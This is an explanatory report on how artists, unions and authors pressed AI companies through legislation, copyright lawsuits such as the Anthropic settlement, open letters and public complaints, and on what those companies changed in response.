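AB 2602 is the clearest success for artists. SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, which restricts companies that hire performers and takes its core phrase from an earlier union contract. The studios had little reason to fight the bill because they had already accepted the same rule in that contract, though only after the actors went on strike.

The ELVIS Act was more of a joint victory for artists and record labels. Artists argued for it publicly, while the labels contributed money, lobbyists and long-standing ties to Nashville. The labels would probably have sought some protection anyway, because fake songs imitating their artists compete with real ones. Their right to sue under the act suggests that they helped shape the text as well as supporting it.

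The NO FAKES Act mixes the two patterns. SAG-AFTRA helped draft the original bill, and artists kept lobbying as it changed. *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable With Over 20 Artists*, from Senator Blackburn's office, describes one meeting between senators and the bill's supporters. The ban on selling the right, the limits on licenses and the exemption for union contracts all serve performers. The first two also restrict labels and studios, which had no obvious reason to ask for them. This suggests that artists had real influence within the coalition.

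The campaigns had less influence over the bill's boundaries. S&P Global (2026) described a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. Its members could agree on a ban on unauthorized replicas because it threatened none of their main businesses, but a rule on AI training would have split them. The bill had still not passed the Senate by late November, which shows that corporate support isn't enough by itself.

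## Copyright lawsuits and the price of training data

Laws on voice and likeness do not regulate AI training, and the Hollywood contracts barely restrict it, so in the United States the dispute over training has gone mostly to the courts. Lawsuits particularly suit book authors and illustrators because antitrust law discourages freelancers from agreeing on a price for their work but does not stop them from suing as a group and negotiating a price in a settlement.

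### How a lawsuit puts pressure on a developer

A copyright suit can hurt an AI company long before a verdict. If the case survives the early motions, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This process, called discovery, can reveal where a developer got its data, which few companies disclose voluntarily.

Class certification multiplies the possible damages because it lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. US copyright law also lets owners who registered their works in time claim statutory damages, which are set per work and require no proof of loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 for willful infringement. For hundreds of thousands of works, even the minimum would total more than $100 million.

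A company in that position has good reason to settle. The settlement sets a price before any appeals court has decided whether the company broke the law. That price does not bind anyone else, but lawyers in other cases can cite it.

### Who brought the cases

| Plaintiffs | Main cases | Who was behind the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) | Individual artists and private law firms |
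| Authors | *Authors Guild v. OpenAI* (2023) | An artists' association and individual authors |
| Authors | *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2024) | Individual authors and private law firms |
| News publishers | *The New York Times v. Microsoft* (2023), which also names OpenAI | Companies |
| Record labels | Suits against the music generators Suno and Udio (2024) | Companies |
| Film studios | *Disney v. Midjourney* (2025) | Companies |

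*Authors Guild v. OpenAI* is the only one of these cases with an artists' organization among its plaintiffs. In *Andersen*, three illustrators sued the makers of image generators in January 2023. A judge let their main copyright claims proceed to discovery in August 2024.

Law firms that bring class actions usually pay the costs themselves and collect a fee only if they win, so authors can bring cases they could never afford on their own. This also encourages the firms to focus on the claims most likely to pay. In the Anthropic case, those turned out to be about piracy rather than the training that artists had mainly campaigned against.

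### How Anthropic obtained its books

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's 2025 fair use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* draws heavily on what their lawyers learned in discovery.

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, or LibGen. A year later the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog."

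Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. Turvey asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

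### The June 2025 ruling on fair use

Alsup considered three uses of the books separately:

- **Training** was fair use. He found it highly transformative, because the models learned from the books in order to produce new text. The authors did not allege that Claude, Anthropic's AI service, had given users infringing copies of their work.
- **Scanning purchased books** was fair use for a narrower reason. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed, and the company did not share the files.
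- **Keeping a permanent library of pirated books** was not fair use. Each pirated copy took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought, and the company kept books that it had decided not to use for training.

Judge William Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy only for training and then deleted it. He did not need to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies.

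The authors also argued that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but held that copyright does not protect authors against such competition. He compared their argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more rival authors.

Under this ruling, a developer needs a lawful copy of a book but not a license to train on it. The copy can be secondhand, in which case the author earns nothing from the sale. The court therefore ruled against the way Anthropic first acquired its library but approved a cheap alternative that gives authors no royalty and no say in whether their books are used for training.

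### From three authors to 482,460 books

The authors' lawyers had proposed two classes, one for pirated books and one for purchased books used in training. In July 2025 Alsup certified a class for piracy only. His fair use ruling on training therefore binds only the three named authors and their companies, and other authors remain free to sue Anthropic over training.

The class action increased the damages Anthropic could owe. Alsup's ruling lists six pirated books by the three authors. At $150,000 per book, the maximum statutory damages would have been $900,000. For the 482,460 books eventually on the class's list, the maximum was about $72.4 billion, and the ordinary minimum was about $362 million.

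Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to review the class certification, and Alsup set a trial for December 1, 2025. In August, before any review or trial took place, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, roughly four times the ordinary minimum in statutory damages but about 2% of the maximum.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) explains why the authors might accept so much less than the maximum. They could have lost class certification on appeal or lost at trial. Courts might also have reduced or overturned a huge verdict, because they have questioned whether enormous totals of statutory damages violate due process. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026.

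By April, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the listed books. Class actions usually have a claim rate of around 10%, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The award was large enough to be worth claiming, and the Guild, other writers' groups and more than 170 publishers had helped the administrator find rights holders. Rights holders submitted only 350 valid requests to leave the class on time, covering 1,802 books.

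### What an author receives

Divided equally, $1.5 billion comes to about $3,109 for each of the 482,460 books. The court allowed these deductions:

- $101,561,111 in fees for the class lawyers.
- $2,635,197 for the lawyers' past expenses.
- Up to $18,220,000 for future expenses, including the cost of administering the settlement.
- $45,000 for the three lead plaintiffs, or $15,000 each.

These leave about $1.378 billion, or $2,855 per listed book. Only books that someone has claimed receive money, so the 440,490 claimed books should get about $3,127 each, before interest. The first installment, due in the week of November 23, 2026, was $2,203.56 per book, or about 70% of the total, so the full award should be around $3,148.

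| One book | First installment | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Author who owns all the rights | $2,203.56 | $3,148 |
| Author who splits equally with a publisher | $1,101.78 | $1,574 |
| Each of two coauthors, after an equal split with a publisher | $550.89 | $787 |

The 70% matches the $1.05 billion total of the first three of Anthropic's four scheduled payments. The last payment, $450 million, is due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing, which took place in November 2026.

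The lawyers had first asked for 20% of the fund, then for 12.5%. Martínez-Olguín awarded about 6.8%, which was still 3.75 times the normal value of their hours. Compared with their second request, the award left about $195 more for each claimed book.

Publishers share the money because an exclusive license usually gives them a legal interest in a book's copyright. The default for trade and university press books is an equal split, while the split for textbooks depends on the contract. Authors who self-publish or have regained their rights keep the whole award.

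Some authors had to defend their share of the Anthropic settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reported in September that many had found incorrect claims by their publishers when they checked the settlement portal. Authors can challenge a claim, but according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, a book still in dispute is left out of the first round of payments. If the two sides cannot agree, a special master decides, and neither side can appeal.

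### Books outside the settlement

The class includes only books that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror and that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. The owner must also have registered the book with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

Registration determines who can claim statutory damages. The owner of an unregistered book would have to prove an actual loss or show that Anthropic profited from that book. For a single pirated copy, the provable loss might be little more than the retail price. A class of such owners would have had far less power to force a settlement.

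The rule excluded some authors through no fault of their own. Publishing contracts often make the publisher responsible for registration, and some publishers never registered the books. Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for awards they lost this way, and the Guild urged other publishers to do the same. The rule also disadvantaged foreign books whose owners had no reason to register them in the United States. Eight Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen the class.

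Books that Anthropic took only from Books3 do not qualify either. According to Alsup, these include Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, although Johnson was a lead plaintiff.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overruled these objections, partly because owners of excluded books keep their right to sue. But for an author who cannot claim statutory damages, a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover.

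### What Anthropic got in return

Class members gave up claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to August 25, 2025. They kept any claims over Claude's output and anything Anthropic does later. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) contrasts this with the proposed Google Books settlement, which a court rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims.

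Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate sites, except any it is legally required to keep as evidence. It does not have to delete or retrain any model. Some authors asked for deletion, a licensing scheme or credit in Claude's answers, but the court considered these requests beyond the scope of the settlement.

Anthropic stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on files from the two sites. Alsup had found that the company used parts of those collections to train various models. Both can be true if the models in Alsup's finding were internal. Anthropic's statement does not cover Books3.

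The $1.5 billion therefore pays for past piracy rather than for a license, so it is a poor guide to what a court or a negotiator would charge for training on a lawfully bought book. If other judges follow Alsup, AI companies will owe nothing for that training.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and the flooded market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reached a similar result for almost opposite reasons. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances."

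He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- **Copying.** A model might reproduce the book, so that readers no longer need to buy it. Experts could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama, so this argument failed.
- **Lost license fees.** Authors might lose the chance to charge for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every unlicensed use costs the owner a hypothetical fee. Alsup had rejected it too.
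- **Market dilution.** AI might produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer. Chhabria thought that this argument would often win.

Judge Vince Chhabria called Judge William Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write "inapt," since one person with an AI model can produce countless books with very little effort. He expected the harm to sales to vary by type of book and author. AI romance novels might displace human ones, he thought, while people who want a particular celebrity's memoir would probably still buy it. New novelists might never find readers, even if famous ones lost few sales.

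The authors lost because they barely argued dilution. Their complaint did not mention it, and they offered no data on their own sales. Meta's expert found no effect on those sales in the period shortly after Llama 3's release. The authors would have needed to show that Llama could produce competing books, that readers bought them instead of the plaintiffs' books, and that training on copyrighted books made the problem worse.

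Chhabria's criticism of the schoolchildren comparison is convincing, because copyright exists partly to make writing worth the effort, and the scale of competition affects whether it is. Meta and a group of law professors had a serious reply, that copyright has never protected authors from rivals who do not copy their expression. Chhabria answered that the competing works come from a product that did copy it. Higher courts will probably have to settle this disagreement.

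Even if courts accept the dilution argument, it may be hard to use in a class action. Piracy affected every book in the Anthropic class in much the same way, but dilution affects a romance writer, a gardening author and a memoirist differently. A judge might find that they have too little in common to form one class, and without a class, much of the financial pressure on AI companies disappears.

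Discovery also showed why Meta had no licenses. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on them, but individual authors, not publishers, usually held the rights to license books for training, and no organization could license those rights collectively. Only one publisher named a price. After Meta's staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to use the pirated books and dropped the talks.

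McDonald Hopkins' *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers* notes that the claims over Meta's downloads from pirate libraries continued after the fair use ruling.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* and the appeals

Developers lost on appeal in a case about non-generative AI. The startup Ross Intelligence had used editorial material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. The trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025, and a federal appeals court did the same on September 29, 2026.

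| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | New text | New text | Search results |
| Was training transformative? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did competition from the AI product count? | No | Yes, but the authors lacked evidence | Yes |
| Did lost fees for training licenses count? | No | No | Yes |

*Ross* helps artists most on the question of whether the law protects a market for training licenses. If courts accept that it does, every license a developer signs becomes evidence against developers that do not pay. But Ross's tool was not generative AI, and it competed directly with the service whose material Ross copied. The decision also does not bind courts in California or New York, where most of the major cases are. Anthropic settled its case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training.

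### Music companies trade lawsuits for licenses

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The deals provided for new services that would use licensed music. Warner said its artists and songwriters could decide whether Suno used their names, voices and likenesses.

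The labels won a continuing license, while the book authors had won only a payment for past use. The labels own or control huge catalogs, so a developer can license millions of recordings in one negotiation. A label can also refuse a bad offer and keep suing, which few individual musicians could afford.

The musicians' share is less certain. It depends on each artist's contract and on how the label divides income that isn't tied to a particular song. Permission to use a voice may be worth more to a well-known singer than to a session musician whose playing helped train the system.

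### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The next major ruling on generative AI may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen cases, including those brought by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, were moved to his court in April 2025 to be handled together. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training is fair use.

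OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers answer that the companies made unlicensed copies to build products that compete with the originals. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion if every work qualified and counted separately, though OpenAI could dispute both conditions.

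On November 6, Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organizations outside the case. Five entertainment unions, including SAG-AFTRA and both branches of the WGA, filed a joint brief supporting the *Times*. In 2024 the WGA had asked the studios, which own most scripts, to act against AI companies, and with this brief it took a side itself.

A victory for the *Times* would make film and television libraries more valuable as training data, but the 2026 contracts do not require studios to share any licensing income with the unions' members. The unions' main gain would be having more to bargain over in 2030.

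The brief from the Computer and Communications Industry Association makes the main legal argument on the other side. It calls training "among the most clearly transformative uses" a court has considered, because developers copy works to analyze them, not for anyone to read. The argument is strong, since Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative. If other judges agree, market dilution is the best remaining argument for many authors, and several other briefs attack it.

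Some supporters of OpenAI, including Midjourney and the investment firm Khosla Ventures, have an obvious financial interest. Others do not, including the American Council of the Blind, which filed jointly with library associations and technology trade groups. The Authors Alliance and the writer Kevin Kelly also backed fair use, so the artists' organizations cannot claim to speak for every writer.

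Two briefs suggest possible compromises. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. The talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, argued that training licenses are workable. If they are, developers have less reason to say they cannot pay for what they use.

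The US government filed in support of fair use for AI training. Its position is more favorable to developers than the Copyright Office's 2025 report, which found that only some training may qualify as fair use. Judge Stein does not have to follow either, but the plaintiffs can no longer present the Office's analysis as the government's settled view.

On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs, placing the government's last. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not mention the briefs on the other side. It also quoted the law professor Matthew Sag, whose brief Hendrix lists as supporting neither party.

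### Opposite results in London and Munich

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its main claim, about training, because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability's image model was not itself an "infringing copy," since it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over watermarks.

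In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs. The court held that lyrics a model has memorized are copies, and that the text-and-data-mining exception, which lets others copy works for computer analysis, did not cover them.

Alsup had also assumed that Anthropic's models memorized books, but he still found the training fair. Memorization mattered more in Munich partly because European copyright law relies on specific exceptions and has no general fair use defense. American book authors also have no organization like GEMA, the plaintiff in the German case, which can both sue over songs and license them. A developer that loses to GEMA in court can then negotiate with it.

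### How far artists caused these results

The authors who sued have a strong claim to have caused Anthropic's payment. Anthropic fought the case and agreed to pay only after Alsup rejected its defense on piracy and certified the class. No richer party forced Anthropic to pay, since the publishers that now share the money did not bring the suit. But the authors' lawyers were essential, and the Authors Guild contributed most clearly afterward, by helping authors claim their money.

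The settlement meets the artists' demand for compensation, but not their demands for credit and the right to refuse future training. Discovery gave the public some transparency about Anthropic's sources, but the settlement does not require the company to disclose its training data in future.

Lawsuits against other AI companies may also have changed how Anthropic obtained books. Anthropic had already grown cautious about pirated books for legal reasons when it started looking for lawful copies in early 2024. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta by then, but Bartz had not yet sued Anthropic. The timing alone cannot prove that the earlier cases contributed.

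Artists had less to do with the music licenses. The labels had their own catalogs to protect and enough money to sue without a campaign. Pressure from musicians may, however, have made them more careful about consent for voices. The unions' brief in New York has not yet produced any result. If Stein rules for the publishers, the brief's influence will be hard to trace among 56 briefs unless he adopts an argument that only the unions made.

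## Public pressure on AI companies and what the companies changed

Artists also appealed to AI companies directly, through open letters, press statements and refusals to take part. These methods cost much less than a strike or a lawsuit, but a company that makes a concession can usually reverse it later because it has signed no agreement.

### Two open letters

On July 18, 2023, the Authors Guild sent an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. It had more than 9,000 signatures by the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9,000 authors rebuke AI companies* (2023). By late September more than 15,000 writers and supporters had signed, according to the Authors Guild (2023), which has about 13,000 members. The signers included Margaret Atwood, Dan Brown and Nora Roberts.

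The letter asked the companies to:

- get permission before using copyrighted work in generative AI
- pay writers for past and continuing use
- pay writers for the use of their work in AI output, even if the output breaks no law

The last request went beyond copyright, so authors could not have won it in a lawsuit. The Guild also proposed a new organization that would license books on authors' behalf, negotiate fees with AI companies and pass on the money. Its licenses would cover past use, but they would cover future use only for authors who opted in. Meta found no such organization when it looked into licensing books.

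The Guild's account of the letter mentions no reply from any of the six companies. In September 2023 the Guild sued OpenAI.

Musicians made a similar appeal on April 2, 2024, when the Artist Rights Alliance, a nonprofit run by musicians, published a letter from more than 200 artists, including Billie Eilish, Nicki Minaj and Pearl Jam. They asked developers, platforms and streaming services to pledge not to build or use AI music tools that replace human artists or deny them fair pay.

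The Artist Rights Alliance's *200+ Artists Call on AI Developers, Tech Platforms Not to Devalue Music* (2024) objected to voice cloning, to training on music without permission, and to the use of AI tracks to "dilute royalty obligations." Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to plays, so AI tracks can reduce human musicians' royalties even if nobody has copied their songs. If a service pays out $1 million and AI tracks get 5% of the plays, human musicians share $950,000.

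The Alliance's director said "We're not thinking about legislation here" in Axios' *Top musicians among hundreds warning against replacing human artists with AI* (2024). She wanted technology companies to cooperate instead. But the letter named no company, as Music Week noted, so no particular company had to respond. No major company appears to have taken the pledge.

In June 2025 another group of authors wrote to the big US publishers instead, asking them to promise never to release books "created by machines." Their petition drew more than 1,100 signatures in under 24 hours, according to OPB's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025). Publishers were a more promising target because they need their authors' next books, whereas an AI developer that has already copied a novel needs nothing more from the novelist.

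### Opt-outs from image training

In 2022, the British startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had trained on pictures from the web without asking the artists. That December, the company agreed to let artists keep their work out of a later version, Stable Diffusion 3. The decision followed a "heated public debate," according to MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022).

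The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst founded Spawning, the organization that ran the website Have I Been Trained. Artists could search the training data there for their pictures and mark them for exclusion. The deadline for exclusions was March 3, 2023, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

Spawning counted 80 million opt-outs, about 3.5% of the 2.3 billion images in the training data. Only about 40,000 came from individuals using the website. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) attributes the rest to platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as the stock-image company Shutterstock.

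Many artists did not know about the scheme, and those who did had to deal with their images one at a time, so the low number of individual requests does not show that artists were content. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* estimates that excluding 100 million images would cost artists $25 million, if each image takes one minute and an artist's time is worth $15 an hour. That was about a quarter of what Stability AI had raised. Artists also had no practical way to find every copy of a picture that other people had reposted.

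The artists' complaints probably influenced Stability AI. In a statement to Congress, the company defended training as fair use but acknowledged "the depth of feeling on these issues among creators," and repeated that it would honor opt-outs (Stability AI, 2023). It also had a legal reason to honor them, at least in Europe, where copyright owners can opt their work out of commercial data mining.

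Stability AI released the first downloadable version of Stable Diffusion 3 on June 12, 2024, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI launches Stable Diffusion 3* (2024). This was 18 months after the promise. An artist can't tell from the model's pictures whether the company kept its promise. The opt-out also didn't affect earlier versions, which people had already downloaded and could keep using.

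### Filters for artists' styles

Illustrators also complained that users could type an artist's name and get pictures in that artist's style. In September 2023 OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 3 would decline requests for images in the style of a living artist. This went further than the law required, since copyright does not generally protect a style.

OpenAI itself decided what the filter blocked. In March 2025, users of a newer OpenAI image generator flooded social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI said that it refused the styles of individual living artists but allowed those of studios. This distinction gave little protection to Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist who co-founded Ghibli and directed its best-known films. Such a filter also leaves the training data unchanged, so the model may still be able to produce an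 artist's style if a user describes it without naming the artist.

### Scarlett Johansson and the "Sky" voice

In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, one of them called Sky. That month the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actor Scarlett Johansson to provide a sixth, and she declined. He approached her team again on May 10, 2024, three days before OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold more natural spoken conversations.

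The launch drew attention to Sky, an OpenAI voice that many listeners thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson. According to *Statement from Scarlett Johansson*, even friends and family noticed the similarity, and she hired lawyers to ask how OpenAI had made the voice. OpenAI began talking to her team on May 15 and stopped using Sky on May 19.

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) denies that the Sky voice imitated Scarlett Johansson's. It says that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom the company had chosen from more than 400 applicants before it contacted Johansson. The dates it gives support this account of the casting, but they don't explain why Sam Altman approached Johansson again so close to the launch. The similarity of the voices could also have misled listeners, whatever OpenAI intended.

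Johansson clearly caused OpenAI to withdraw the voice. The company had used it for almost eight months but dropped it within days of her complaint, citing respect for her. It may also have feared a lawsuit like Bette Midler's. A little-known voice actor would have had a weaker legal claim and much less publicity.

The actress behind Sky may have lost income when OpenAI withdrew the voice, because the company had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices. OpenAI did not accuse her of doing anything wrong.

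### The tool that OpenAI promised to creators

On May 7, 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their work and decide whether OpenAI could train on it. The tool was supposed to recognize text, images, audio and video, so artists would not have to exclude their files one by one. OpenAI planned to release it by 2025.

Critics immediately objected to the plan. One musician complained that it ignored the work OpenAI had already collected (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool and that companies would still use it to defend what they were doing.

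OpenAI missed its deadline for releasing an opt-out tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the company had last mentioned the tool in August 2024, when a spokesperson said it was still in development. Tsai's *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority." The tool does not appear to have launched since. OpenAI therefore got some credit for responding to artists without changing how it trained its models.

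### Sora 2 and the dispute over opting out

OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, in early 2024. In February 2025 its executives went to Los Angeles to offer the studios partnerships, but the studios declined. According to Steinberg (2025), in *OpenAI can’t afford to ignore Hollywood’s warning*, they were worried about how OpenAI would use their data and about a union backlash. So the unions had some effect on OpenAI's business before they made any demand about the later product.

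OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing videos. A feature called "cameo" let people make a replica of themselves and choose which users could put it in a scene.

The day before OpenAI launched Sora 2, Reuters reported that the app could use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, but was not supposed to generate recognizable public figures without their permission. Studios had to list individual characters or report particular videos and could not exclude everything they owned with one request, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025).

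Two people who dealt with OpenAI before the launch described the rule for actors differently. They said that Sora 2 would include actors unless they opted out, according to Lee and Masunaga's *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*. OpenAI disputed this and said it had always meant to give public figures control. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* reports that talent agencies accused the company of misleading them by telling some rights holders that they had to opt out and others that they didn't.

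Users soon posted videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario. Another video showed a synthetic Michael Jackson taking a selfie with the actor Bryan Cranston. The talent agency WME opted out all its clients. It told OpenAI that this applied "regardless of whether IP rights holders have opted out," the Los Angeles Times reported. A studio usually owns a film character, but the actor who played the role has a separate interest in their own face and voice. Without WME's condition, a studio that let Sora 2 use a character might also have let it use the actor's face and voice.

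On October 3, three days after the launch, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness." He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

On October 6, the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade association, insisted in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job. The agency CAA complained two days later. On October 9, SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members that "Opt-out isn't consent" but credited OpenAI for the cameo feature, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, MPR News (2025) reported.

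Cranston had told SAG-AFTRA that Sora 2 was generating his voice and likeness without his consent. On October 20 he, OpenAI, the union, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its filters and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The parties also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI already supported.

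### What the artists changed in Sora 2

The joint statement says that OpenAI required people to opt in "from the start." If that is true, Cranston and the union got OpenAI to enforce an existing rule better and commit to it publicly, not to adopt a new one. If the two people who described an opt-out for actors were right, OpenAI gave up much more than it admitted. The union's early praise for the cameo feature fits OpenAI's account but doesn't show what the company had told the agencies.

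The change for characters was larger, but the union can take less credit for it, because OpenAI would probably have made it even if no actor had complained. Altman promised it almost a week before SAG-AFTRA's memo and attributed it to feedback from users, rights holders and other groups. The studios had an obvious interest in controlling their characters, and OpenAI risked being sued. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the character videos would infringe copyright. Disney and Universal had already sued Midjourney over similar output.

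Neither change fully worked. Users were still finding ways around the limits in November, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Sora's closure in 2026

Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed before any money changed hands, when OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would discontinue Sora, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app closed on April 26. OpenAI set September 24 as the closing date for the version that let other companies build on the technology, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

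OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generation app, because the app used a lot of computing power and the company was short of it, not because of pressure from artists. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. A spokesperson said the research team would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI also dropped its plans to add video generation to ChatGPT, according to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026).

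SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, said in October that the opt-in policy "must be durable." The app the policy covered lasted less than seven months. Altman said OpenAI would eventually apply its approach across its products, but a blog post and a joint statement give performers no obvious way to hold the company to that.

### Agreements with voice companies

SAG-AFTRA has also signed agreements with AI companies. In 2024 it made deals with Replica Studios, which produced voices for video games, and Narrativ, an online marketplace where advertisers can license replicas of actors' voices. It reached another with Ethovox, a company that voice actors own and manage.

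Ethovox is the most unusual of the three because its agreement covers training. The company is building a foundation model for speech, a general system that learns from many voices. Actors can choose to license their recordings for training, and the union's terms provide for consent and payment. When SAG-AFTRA told members about the deal, it acknowledged that some voice actors would not want to work with AI companies.

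Voluntary agreements between an actors' union and an AI voice company can produce detailed rules without a strike, because both sides want a deal. The company gets recordings with clear permission, which it can advertise to cautious customers, and the actors get a new source of income. But only a company that wants the union's approval has a reason to sign. A competitor that collects voices from the internet avoids the cost of licensing and may be able to charge less. Actors who refuse to take part can also still lose work to the voices that others have licensed.

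### Artists leaving Instagram and Facebook

Independent illustrators have no union contract with the platforms where they show their work. CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (November 2026) reported on more than a dozen artists dealing with AI copies. Matty Burnham, a British watercolor painter, found an account that made AI versions of his paintings and sold them through fake profiles on Facebook, Instagram and the shopping service Shopify. He traced it to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it.

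Meta's proposed changes to its terms of service added to the artists' concerns. Some pulled back from Meta's platforms, and others considered leaving entirely, pausing their posts or turning to services such as Patreon and Substack, where followers can pay them directly. The headline overstates this evidence, and there is no count of how many artists have left.

Meta is not known to have changed the terms in response, though the report appeared only in late November. It has little reason to, because an illustrator who leaves Instagram is one user among billions. The illustrator also loses an audience built up over years, and leaving doesn't stop the copying. The person impersonating Burnham could go on selling fakes on Facebook after Burnham had closed his own account. The actors who objected to Sora 2, by contrast, had agencies that could withdraw hundreds of famous clients at once, and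 studios with large legal departments were complaining at the same time.

### Why companies changed outputs more readily than training

Companies responded much faster to complaints about what their products generated than to complaints about training:

| Subject of the complaint | Earlier practice | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky's voice | In use since September 2023 | OpenAI stopped using it | Four days after talks with Johansson's team began |
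| Characters in Sora 2 | Opt-out | OpenAI promised controls closer to opt-in | Three days from launch to promise |
| Real people in Sora 2 | Opt-in, by OpenAI's account, with weak filters | Stronger filters and a public commitment | 20 days from launch to joint statement |
| Training of Stable Diffusion | No opt-out | Opt-out from a later version | 18 months from promise to release |
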